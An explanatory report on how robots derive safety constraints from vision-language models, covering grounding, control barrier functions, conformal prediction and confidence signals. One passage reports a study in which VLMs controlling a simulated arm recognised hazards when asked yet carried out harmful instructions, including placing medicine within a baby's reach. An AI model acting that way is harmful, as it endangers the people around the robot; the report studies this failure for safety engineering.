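# Conformal prediction and calibrated uncertainty for robot safety constraints inferred by vision-language models

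## How does a robot get safety constraints from a vision-language model, and where can errors enter?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and produces text. Roboticists have begun to use VLMs to infer from camera images what a robot must not do in its current surroundings, such as drive into an area behind traffic cones or carry a glass of water over a laptop. An ordinary controller then enforces these constraints while the robot moves. A VLM sometimes misses a hazard or reports one that isn't there, and its stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to bound a model's error rate, can quantify this risk. The meaning of that bound depends on how a constraint gets from image to motor command and where errors can enter along the way.

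Robots had safety controllers long before they had VLMs. Those controllers handle geometric constraints well, such as not hitting the table or the robot's own body, but somebody has to define the forbidden states beforehand. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a physical safety filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context. Telling the robot in words has not been enough so far either. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into motion, and Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that explicit safety constraints in the instruction can have little effect on the resulting motions. For these reasons, one model states the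 constraint and a separate controller enforces it.

### From camera image to keep-out region

Suppose a kitchen robot arm is carrying a full glass of water from the sink to a table. An open laptop lies on the counter between them, and the shortest path passes 20 centimetres above its keyboard. A purely geometric check allows the motion because nothing would collide.

In the first step, constraint extraction, the VLM receives the camera image and the fact that the gripper holds a glass of water, and outputs the constraint that the glass must not pass above the laptop. A motor controller can't use that sentence, so the next step, grounding, turns it into a region in the robot's own coordinates. A segmentation model marks the laptop's pixels, a depth camera measures the distance to each of them, and the software uses the camera's known position to convert pixels and distances into points in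 space. Because the constraint contains the word "above", the software then extends the region upwards. Finally, a safety filter checks every command before it reaches the motors and changes it only as much as needed to keep the glass out of the region.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2025) describes a "semantic safety filter" for a seven-joint Franka arm. The software reconstructs each scene from roughly 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images, separates the objects, and gives each one the best-matching label from a fixed list of categories. GPT-4o then generates the constraints from text, which consists of the object labels, the name of the held object, and a short description of the scene supplied by a user or a VLM. A labelling error made before GPT-4o runs can therefore lead to a wrong constraint.

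When a robot carries a cup of water near a laptop, the model lists "above" as an unsafe position relative to the laptop, requires caution near it, and restricts how far the gripper may rotate. None of these constraints apply to a dry sponge, which the robot may carry over the keyboard. To turn "above" into a region in space, the software copies the laptop's point cloud, places the copy higher than the arm can reach, and fits a smooth closed surface around both. The cup may not enter the enclosed space above the laptop. The system has similar procedures for other relations, such as "under" and "around", twelve in all.

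### How the safety filter enforces the region

The filter in this system rests on a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard account. A command u is acceptable if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −κ(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and κ (control engineers usually write α) is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at the boundary it reaches zero. Ames and colleagues prove that if every state offers at least one acceptable command, and h has a nonzero slope at the boundary, then any suitably smooth controller that respects the inequality keeps the robot in the safe set for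 as long as it starts there. The filter itself is a small optimisation problem, which the robot solves afresh at each control step: among the acceptable commands, find the one closest to what the operator or planner wanted.

In a one-dimensional example, the glass is at position x and moves along a line towards the laptop, whose edge lies at 0.50 metres. The command u is the glass's velocity, h(x) = 0.50 − x is the remaining distance, and κ(h) = 2h. Since h falls at the speed of the glass, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(0.50 − x). Suppose an operator commands a steady 0.4 metres per second with the joystick. At x = 0.10 the limit is 0.8, so the command passes unchanged. At x = 0.30 the limit equals the command. Beyond that point the filter cuts the speed, to 0.2 at x = 0.40 and 0.02 at x = 0.49, so the glass approaches the edge but never crosses it. A flatter κ lowers the speed limit at any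 given distance, which is how Brunke and colleagues implement "caution". With κ(h) = h/2, the limit at x = 0.40 is only 0.05 metres per second.

Real machines cannot change speed instantly. A glass that moves at 0.4 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 8 centimetres to stop. If it is 5 centimetres from the edge of the permitted space and moving towards it at that speed, it cannot stop in time, even though it is still inside. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains all the states the designer permits, from the safe set, which lies inside it and contains only states from which the robot can stay safe. The mathematical proofs take the constraint set as an input, so their guarantees are relative to that set.

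Brunke and colleagues tested the enforcement on hardware by driving the arm by remote control through 40 trajectories per method, across three tabletop scenes with various held objects. They measured the share of time steps that broke any constraint. When the arm held a cup of water in the scene with a laptop and books, the share was 59.4 percent without a filter and 41.9 percent with a filter that enforced only collision and other physical limits. With the semantic filter, it was zero in this and every other combination of scene and object. The limit on rotation enters the optimisation only as a penalty, so the arm rotates less but has no guarantee about tilt. The test also counted only violations of constraints that the system itself had generated, so it could not detect a hazard that GPT-4o had failed to list.

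### Three places for an error

Extraction can miss a hazard or produce a spurious constraint. A missed hazard is a constraint that should hold in the scene but that the model did not state, or that the enforced region does not cover. A spurious constraint is one that the robot enforces although the scene does not call for it. Brunke and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a separate dataset of just over 50 constraints. When they asked GPT-4o for all constraints in one prompt, it found 78 percent of the true ones, but only 29 percent of those it listed were correct. When they asked about one object and one relation at a time, it found 99 percent of the true constraints, and 60 percent of those it listed were correct.

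The 99 percent figure may be too high. The group adjusted the prompt until accuracy on its validation data was high enough, which tends to inflate the result, and the dataset is small. Even fifty independent cases with no misses would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of almost 6 percent.

Newer models still miss hazards, though much depends on how they are asked. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put twelve VLMs, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, in control of a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. When the researchers asked directly whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve answered yes for more than 87 percent of the hazardous instructions. When the same models had to carry out the instructions, only two refused in more than 70 percent of episodes, and 37.4 percent of episodes across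 all twelve ended in harm. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. This favours a pipeline with a separate extraction step, in which the model is asked about hazards directly. But the researchers asked the direct question only about hazardous scenes, where a model that always answered "risky" would have scored 100 percent, so the scores measure how often models miss hazards but not how often they report hazards that don't exist.

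A model can also make both errors in one answer. Chang and colleagues describe Claude Fable 5.2 placing medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby". The model respected a constraint against bumping into the child, but the danger was that the child could reach the bottle.

Some designs avoid part of this problem by letting a person name the hazard. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a navigation system in which a user says, for example, "don't go under the standing desk", and GPT-4o translates the sentence into a fixed template of object, distance and speed limit. GPT-4o translated correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. This result is reassuring about translation, but it doesn't show whether a model would identify the desk as a hazard unprompted.

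Even when the model states a constraint correctly, errors can enter during grounding, when the robot maps the words to a region of space. The segmentation may miss the object, the depth reading may be off, or the robot may have lost track of its own position. Feng and colleagues list missed detections and drift among the causes of incorrect safe sets in their system. The region can also be too large. In their simulated tasks with exclusion zones ("avoid the swimming pool"), an earlier method that drew overly large regions left the robot stuck short of its goal in 45 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for their own method. Other hazards are hard to express as a region or as a distance from something. Tabbara and colleagues mention a robot that topples an object indirectly, destabilises a stack, or leaves a container standing unsteadily.

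Enforcement fails when the filter's assumptions are false. The model of the robot's motion may be inaccurate, or the motors may be too weak to deliver the command that the inequality requires. The basic optimisation problem in Ames and colleagues assumes no limits on the command. Feng and colleagues use a different kind of filter, which samples possible trajectories over a short horizon, and they state that it does not formally guarantee safety at all later times. Control engineers know these problems well, and in the experiments here they matter less than the errors upstream.

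In the glass example, if a depth error puts the laptop's edge at 0.60 metres when it is really at 0.50, the filter computes h = 0.10 at the true edge and allows 0.2 metres per second, so the water travels out over the keyboard. The inequality holds at every instant, and the log shows no violation. If the VLM never mentioned the laptop, there is no h for it, and the glass crosses at the full 0.4 metres per second. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports such an omission in a simulated hospital, where the VLM listed a trash can and a table but overlooked a wet-floor sign, so no later stage could act on it. A spurious constraint has the opposite effect and can stop the arm needlessly when it is carrying a dry sponge. Under the theorem, the filter also steers the robot back if noise pushes it out of the safe set, but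 it uses the set it was given, even if that set is wrong.

### What a guarantee would have to specify

The laptop's owner could learn almost nothing about its safety from a claim that the VLM is "95 percent accurate". If 50 of 1,000 scenes contain a hazard, a model that never states a constraint is right in 950 scenes but misses every hazard. A model that forbids everything misses no hazards but keeps the robot from ever moving. A useful guarantee therefore has to specify which error it bounds, and a missed-hazard rate has to be calculated over only the scenes that contain a hazard. The guarantee should also specify whether it covers only the sentence the model produced or the region the filter enforced, because a laptop with half its keyboard outside the keep-out region is still a missed hazard.

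The choice of test scenes matters just as much. Brunke and colleagues tested static tabletops, and their results may not hold in a kitchen with a toddler in it. It also matters whether errors are counted per query or per episode, meaning one complete run of a task. A robot may query its VLM a hundred times in one episode. If each query has a 1 percent chance of missing a hazard, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in the episode is 63 percent. If the model instead misses the same hazard on every query or on none, the chance stays near 1 percent, even though the error rate per query is the same.

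Such a rate has to be estimated from scenes that people have already labeled with the correct answer, which are the data that conformal prediction uses. The model's own confidence is not a reliable substitute. Kim and colleagues list poorly calibrated uncertainty among the known weaknesses of these models, along with hallucination and weak spatial grounding.

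## How does conformal prediction turn a model's score into an error bound?

Conformal prediction works without changing the VLM or its unreliable confidence scores. An engineer runs the model on scenes with known correct answers, records its confidence in each correct answer, and picks a cut-off that most of the correct answers pass. In a new scene, the robot keeps every answer that passes the same cut-off instead of choosing a single one. A theorem bounds how often the correct answer is missing from the resulting set.

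Conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2022) set out its theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The original form retrains the model for every possible answer, which is impractical for a large VLM. Roboticists use split conformal prediction, a variant that needs less computation because it leaves the trained model unchanged and requires only a separate batch of labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call it the most widely used version.

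### From labelled scenes to a prediction set

Suppose the kitchen robot from the earlier example, carrying a glass of water, queries its VLM with a multiple-choice question about each object on the counter. The four possible answers are that the glass must avoid the space above the object, must avoid the space above and around it, needs only to slow down near it, or has no constraint. Exactly one answer is correct for each scene, and the VLM assigns the four answers confidences that sum to 1.

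The first ingredient is a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse an answer agrees with the model's output. A common choice is

s(x, y) = 1 − (the model's confidence in answer y for scene x).

Next, the engineer collects a calibration set of n scenes that were not used to train the model, and people label each with its correct answer. For each scene, the engineer computes the score of the *correct* answer, even if the model ranked another answer higher. If the VLM's confidence in the correct answer was 0.9, the score is 0.1, and if it was 0.2, the score is 0.8.

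The engineer then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the error rate the engineer is willing to accept, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In a new scene x, the robot forms the prediction set

C(x) = {all answers y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

Several robotics groups use this same procedure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a language model that chooses a robot's next action from a short list. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot's map, where the answers are the possible labels of each cell.

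With 99 labelled scenes and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.82. The robot then keeps every answer with a VLM confidence of at least 0.18. When the camera shows the open laptop, the VLM returns the confidences in the table below. The thresholds for the two stricter error rates are the 95th and 99th smallest of the same scores, which are 0.92 and 0.98 in this invented example.

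| Candidate constraint for the laptop | Confidence | Score | α = 0.1 (q̂ = 0.82) | α = 0.05 (q̂ = 0.92) | α = 0.01 (q̂ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the space above it | 0.55 | 0.45 | kept | kept | kept |
| Avoid the space above and around it | 0.30 | 0.70 | kept | kept | kept |
| Slow down near it | 0.10 | 0.90 | ruled out | kept | kept |
| No constraint | 0.05 | 0.95 | ruled out | ruled out | kept |

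At α = 0.1 the prediction set contains the first two answers. This rules out moving freely past the laptop but leaves open how much distance the robot should keep from it. The robot could ask a person or, like the planner of Sundarsingh and colleagues, act on the most restrictive answer in the set. At α = 0.01 the set contains all four answers, so it rules nothing out.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose someone later labels the laptop scene, so that its correct answer also gets a score. There are then 100 scores, 99 from the calibration set and one from the laptop scene. Assume for now that no two are equal, so they can be ranked from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest).

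The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no larger than q̂, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The new score exceeds q̂ exactly when at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, which means it has rank 91 or higher among all 100 scores, counting from the smallest. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer, is therefore the probability that the new score has rank 90 or lower.

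Now comes the only assumption. If the 100 scenes are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution, the new scene is no more likely to have the highest score than any of the others, or the second highest, and so on down. Every rank has probability 1/100, and the coverage is 90/100. For general n the same argument gives

P(correct answer in C(x)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

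The inequality follows because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding adds less than 1 to k, so coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1).

The ranks are equally likely regardless of the VLM's quality, even if the VLM is overconfident or its confidences are pure noise.

A VLM that outputs its confidence only in steps of ten percent will give many scenes the same score. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that such ties never push coverage below the target but can push it well above, which makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores removes the problem.

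The n + 1 in the formula for k matters for small calibration sets. An engineer with 20 labelled scenes might set the threshold at the 18th smallest score, so that 90 percent of them pass. By the rank argument, that gives a coverage of 18/21, or 86 percent. The formula gives k = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19, and a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5 percent.

### What exchangeability requires of the labelled scenes

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, which is how the exchangeability assumption is usually justified, but independence is slightly more than the guarantee requires. If somebody photographs 100 scenes in one household, shuffles them, and calibrates on the first 99, the guarantee holds for the hundredth, even though scenes drawn without replacement from a set of 100 are not independent.

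This argument depends on the shuffle. If the 99 calibration scenes come from daytime and the new one from the evening, the order is not random, and the new score may well rank among the highest more often than chance would predict. A long video causes a related problem, because 99 consecutive frames of the same counter are, for this purpose, closer to one scene than to 99. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this by treating a whole environment as one case and scoring it by the largest error anywhere in its map.

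The score function must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration scores. If the calibration scenes were part of the model's training data, their scores would tend to be too low, and so would the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that an engineer who keeps whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set also loses the guarantee. The same applies to prompts, so the validation data on which Brunke and colleagues tuned their GPT-4o prompt could not later serve as a calibration set.

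### The smallest useful calibration set

If there are too few labelled scenes for the chosen α, k is larger than the number of scores. With 50 scenes and α = 0.01, for example, k = ⌈51 × 0.99⌉ = 51, but there are only 50 scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so every prediction set contains every answer. The bound still holds, but the sets don't help identify the correct answer.

For a finite threshold, k must be at most n, and since n is a whole number this is the case when

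(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n.

Multiplying out gives 1 ≤ α(n + 1), and so

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A 10 percent error rate requires at least 9 labelled scenes, a 5 percent rate at least 19, a 1 percent rate at least 99, and a rate of one in a thousand at least 999. At n = 99 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the largest score, so a single odd or mislabelled scene can determine it. When the threshold is close to 1, the prediction sets tend to contain nearly everything, as in the last column of the table.

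If the engineer wants the 1 percent bound to hold among hazardous scenes alone, all 99 calibration scenes have to be hazardous. If one scene in twenty contains a hazard, the engineer has to label about 2,000 scenes to find that many.

### How far one calibration set can fall short

The theorem's 90 percent is an average over the random choice of both the calibration scenes and the next scene. But a developer usually calibrates once and then runs the robot on thousands of new scenes with the same threshold. If the 99 calibration scenes happened to be easy, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90 percent as long as that threshold is in use.

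The size of this effect doesn't depend on the model either. For a given threshold, the long-run coverage is the fraction of all future scenes whose correct answer scores at or below it. If the scenes are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, replacing each calibration score by this fraction produces n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of them, and statisticians have long known its distribution, which is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), in line with the theorem. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, its standard deviation is

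√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

With 99 scenes and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of long-run coverage is √(0.09/101), or 3.0 percentage points. Coverage will usually lie between 84 and 96 percent, with a 6 percent chance of falling below 85 percent. With 999 scenes, the standard deviation is 0.95 points, the usual range is 88 to 92 percent, and the chance of falling below 85 percent is about one in a million. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

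Even so, a larger calibration set mostly reduces the size of the shortfall rather than its likelihood. The chance that long-run coverage falls below 90 percent is 46 percent with 99 scenes and 49 percent with 999. For a safety constraint, a nearly even chance that the robot misses its stated target may be too high.

Developers can reduce the chance of a bad calibration set by raising the threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the exact condition. If δ is the acceptable chance of a bad calibration set, k must be large enough that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α has probability at most δ of being n − k or less. With 99 scenes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives k = 95, so the threshold moves from the 90th to the 95th smallest score. In the laptop scene, the prediction set then also includes "slow down near it".

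A 1 percent error rate requires more calibration scenes. Even with the largest score as the threshold, the chance that n calibration scenes give a true error rate above 1 percent is 0.99 to the power n. That chance is 37 percent for 99 scenes and drops below 5 percent only at 299. For their robot planner, Ren and colleagues used the stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of a bad calibration set, with 400 calibration scenarios and δ = 0.01.

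If a laboratory calibrates on 99 scenes and tests on 100 others, the measured coverage depends on which scenes fall in each set, and its standard deviation rises to 4.2 points. Results of 86 and 94 percent are both within one standard deviation of the 90 percent target, so the lower result doesn't indicate a fault, nor the higher one a better method. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that measured coverage follows a Beta-binomial distribution exactly, assuming only exchangeability and no ties.

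### The guarantee is an average over scenes

Coverage of 90 percent allows one error in ten, and the theorem does not limit which cases the errors fall on. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90 percent group A and 10 percent group B. Prediction sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B have exactly 90 percent coverage. Statisticians call coverage averaged over all cases marginal coverage.

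For a robot that looks for hazards, marginal coverage has the same weakness as plain accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 scenes contain hazards, a 90 percent guarantee allows 100 errors, which could include all 50 hazard scenes. Some errors may also be spurious constraints, as when the right answer is "no constraint" but the prediction set contains only "avoid the space above it".

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They asked two VLMs to judge from a camera image whether a car's planned path would end in a collision within 2.5 seconds. With a coverage target of 90 percent and one final threshold for both safe and unsafe paths, the prediction sets included "unsafe" for only 70.9 percent of the unsafe cases with one model and 66.7 percent with the other. Some of the shortfall may have arisen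 because the test scenarios differed from those in the calibration set. Still, coverage of the unsafe cases was much higher when each label had its own threshold.

Separate thresholds work for a modest number of categories fixed in advance, but not for every individual scene. Vovk proves that when no exact input is likely to recur, a method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α for each input, whatever the distribution, must keep at least a fraction 1 − α of all possible answers on average. For the glass and the laptop, that means an average of at least 3.6 of the four candidates. This is because no calibration set contains a copy of the new camera image, so without further assumptions the data can't rule out that an unlikely answer is the right one for that image.

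Shafer and Vovk (2007) stress in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that a figure such as "90 percent" describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. It is therefore not the probability that the two answers the robot kept for the laptop include the correct one. Sometimes the figure clearly no longer applies once the set is known. If the set contains all four answers, and one of the four must be correct, then it is certainly right. With a more accurate VLM, the threshold might be 0.3, so that an answer needs a confidence of 0.7 to stay in. If no answer reaches 0.7 in a confusing scene, the set is empty and therefore certainly wrong. A programmer should make sure that the robot does not treat an empty set as "no constraint".

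### Valid sets can be useless

The theorem does not limit the size of the sets. If the VLM's confidences were random numbers, calibration would still ensure that the robot met its coverage target, but the robot would keep about 90 percent of the candidates in every scene, chosen at random. Keeping the sets small depends on the model and the score.

The score used above gives the smallest sets on average when the confidences equal the true probabilities, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative score that ranks the answers from most to least confident and adds up the confidences down to and including the answer being scored. In the laptop scene, the four scores would be 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 and 1. This alternative produces larger sets on average, but their size follows the difficulty of the scene more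 closely.

*Inductive randomness predictors* (2025) presents a wider class of methods than split conformal prediction and shows that some of them never produce larger prediction sets and sometimes produce smaller ones. Whether any of them is clearly more useful in practice is an open question.

### Coverage is not a calibrated probability

Conformal prediction does not make a model's probabilities calibrated, although people often say that it "calibrates" the model. Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 55 percent of the answers to which the VLM gives a confidence of 0.55 are correct. After conformal prediction, the 0.55 for "avoid the space above it" is as unreliable as before.

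Conformal prediction uses only the order of the VLM's confidences, so squaring every confidence doesn't change the prediction sets. The 0.55 becomes about 0.30, and the 0.30 becomes 0.09. If the original confidences were calibrated, the new ones are badly off. But squaring preserves their order, so the same calibration scene sets the threshold, and the cut-off moves from 0.18 to 0.18², about 0.03.

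Conversely, a calibrated probability does not limit the share of hazards that the robot misses. Suppose that 5 percent of scenes contain a hazard and that a VLM reports a hazard probability of 5 percent for every scene. The VLM is perfectly calibrated, but a robot that reacts only to probabilities above 10 percent will miss every hazard. The VLM's probabilities would provide such a limit only in the ideal case where they were the true probabilities for each individual scene. The robot could then collect the most likely answers until their probabilities added up to 90 percent, and it would need no calibration set.

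Current VLMs fall short of that ideal. Marques and colleagues also tested a rule that treated the raw probabilities as accurate, again with a target of 90 percent. It raised an alarm for 20.1 percent of the unsafe paths with Qwen3-VL-8B and for 78.1 percent with Cosmos-Reason2-8B. Both are fairly small open-weight models, and larger ones may do better. But without labelled scenes, a developer using the raw probabilities could not have known which result to expect.

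## Which confidence signals can be read from a vision-language model, and how reliable are they?

The kitchen robot's prediction sets were built from four confidence scores, such as 0.55 for "avoid the space above the laptop". A developer can get these scores from a VLM in several ways, and the choice determines how large the prediction sets are and which hazards they miss.

| Signal | What the developer needs | Extra time per query | Typical failure |
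|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | Access to token probabilities | Almost none | High confidence in wrong answers |
| Confidence stated in words | Text output | A few more words, or one more query | Little connection to the image |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text output | One query per sample | The same error every time |
| Disagreement across models, prompts or altered images | Output from every member | One query per member | Errors that members share |
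| Linear probe on hidden states | Model internals and labelled scenes | Almost none | Scenes unlike the training scenes |
| Distance between image and text embeddings | An embedding model | One pass through a small network | Right objects, wrong arrangement |

Time matters because the robot may be moving while it waits. At 0.4 metres per second, the glass travels 20 centimetres in half a second. If a query takes that long, the glass travels two metres during ten queries in a row. Running the queries in parallel removes most of the delay but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

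### Token probabilities

A VLM writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt lists four options and asks for one letter, software can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to 1. Models may favour a letter regardless of which option it labels, so developers often shuffle the options.

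Token probabilities take the least computation to obtain of any confidence signal, but many developers can't get them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) notes that current proprietary models often don't expose them. Of the six model configurations in that study, only an open-weight model with its reasoning step switched off returned usable probabilities.

Where the probabilities are available, their quality varies a lot. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight VLMs 34,912 camera frames from mobile robots and asked whether each situation was safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mainly from measured distances to people and obstacles. The researchers correlated the probability of the chosen answer with whether that answer was correct. The correlation should be clearly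 positive if the probability is a useful signal.

With image-only prompts, the correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.29 and 0.35 for Qwen2.5-VL, depending on how many past frames the prompt included. For InternVL, it fell to about −0.5 with the longest histories, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence. Adding motion and lidar readings to the prompt made InternVL's correlation slightly positive at those same history lengths. A developer who changes the prompt therefore has to check the signal again.

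Even Qwen's positive correlation is of limited use for finding hazards. From images alone, Qwen classified 72 to 73 percent of the frames correctly, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6 percent. No model recognised more than 1.06 percent of the unsafe frames in any configuration. If "potentially unsafe" counts as a warning, InternVL warned before 84 of 86 unsafe events, although most of its warnings came too early to count as actionable. All three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

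### Calibration error and temperature scaling

Correlation measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers use expected calibration error (ECE) to measure whether the numbers themselves match reality. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. With N answers in total and n_b answers in bin b,

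ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|.

The following invented example uses 100 answers to the question "is this object a hazard for the glass?"

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

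The ECE is 0.12, so the model's confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. Here it is always too high.

Like plain accuracy, ECE can hide missed hazards. Unsafe frames make up only 4 percent of Farooq and colleagues' data, so a model that called every unsafe frame safe with full confidence would add at most 0.04 to its ECE.

The standard correction, temperature scaling, raises each confidence p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The developer chooses a single temperature, T, to maximize the likelihood of the correct answers in a set of labelled scenes. A temperature above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident. With T = 2, the four confidences for the laptop change from 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.41, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.12.

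Temperature scaling keeps each scene's answers in the same order, so the robot's best guess doesn't change. It also can't repair a signal like InternVL's, because it only moves the confidences closer together or further apart. For a question with two possible answers, it leaves conformal prediction sets unchanged because it preserves the order of confidences across scenes. With four answers, it can change that order and therefore the sets, so the developer should fit the temperature T on scenes outside the calibration set.

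### Confidence stated in words

Any VLM can be prompted to state its confidence, so stated confidence is the natural choice for commercial models, but the number may have little to do with the scene. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) replaced or removed parts of a VLM's written reasoning, and also examined cases where the model had expressed doubt about its own reasoning. The stated confidence changed little. It was consistently least connected to the visual part of the reasoning, and training a model for better calibration sometimes further weakened the overall connection between confidence and reasoning.

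A model can therefore have a low ECE because it has learned how often it is right on a given kind of question. Its "90 percent sure" about the laptop might reflect its record on kitchen questions more than anything on this particular counter. That number is little help in deciding which of two kitchen scenes needs a closer look.

The wording of the request makes some difference. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah et al., 2025) asked agents in the video game Minecraft how confident they were in what they perceived and in what they planned to do, across 30 tasks. Their answers were better calibrated when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis first than when it was a plain question. The benefit varied by model, and the agents still struggled when several explanations fitted what they saw.

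*VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted high-confidence wrong answers by cause and found that the largest group came from visual hallucination, in which the model misperceived something or described something that wasn't there. Such errors are a problem for systems that send only low-confidence cases to a person. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which checks photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses against written safety rules. The VLM returns a verdict, a confidence and an explanation, and people review the cases with low confidence. A violation that the model confidently overlooks does not reach a reviewer this way.

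### Agreement among repeated samples

A VLM's output is partly random, so a developer can ask the same question ten times and use the share of samples that give a particular answer as the confidence in that answer. This method needs only text output, but it overstates confidence because the samples agree far more often than the model's accuracy justifies.

Derner had three recent small models, each with and without a reasoning step, classify household instructions as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. All ten samples agreed on 74 to 98 percent of the 432 calibration instructions, depending on the configuration, so for most instructions ten queries gave no more information than one. The scenes were text descriptions, so the test doesn't show how often samples agree when a model misreads an image.

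Agreement between samples is also weak evidence of correctness on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which language models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list. The 48 percent error rate doesn't carry over to robots, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and household hazards are a different task. High agreement on wrong answers is probably a problem for robots too, because a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it in every sample.

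Extra queries are more useful when they request different information. Derner added one query in which the model rated ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1, then used logistic regression to combine these ratings with the ten-sample vote. To compare signals, Derner assigned a penalty to each error, with 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. In cross-validation, the average penalty per instruction was 0.374 with the vote alone and 0.251 with the combination. Combining the ratings with one set of stated probabilities gave 0.306 using two queries instead of eleven, so it is the better choice for a robot with little time.

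### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble compares answers from several models, several wordings of the prompt, or several altered copies of the image, instead of repeated answers from one model to the same input. When the members disagree, the robot treats the answer as uncertain. This works well if the members make different errors.

Suppose two VLMs each miss 10 percent of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 1 percent of cases. If their misses have correlation ρ, the probability is

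0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

With ρ = 0.53, this comes to 5.8 percent, so the second model catches fewer than half of the hazards the first one missed. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 VLMs from eight families on general questions about images and found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from different families. Within a family, the correlation was 0.67. Bugaud estimates that all 17 models together were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. On 1.5 to 6.5 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, the most accurate model was right but the majority outvoted it.

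Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model. This doesn't make the laptop any safer, because an ensemble will miss a hazard that is hard for every model.

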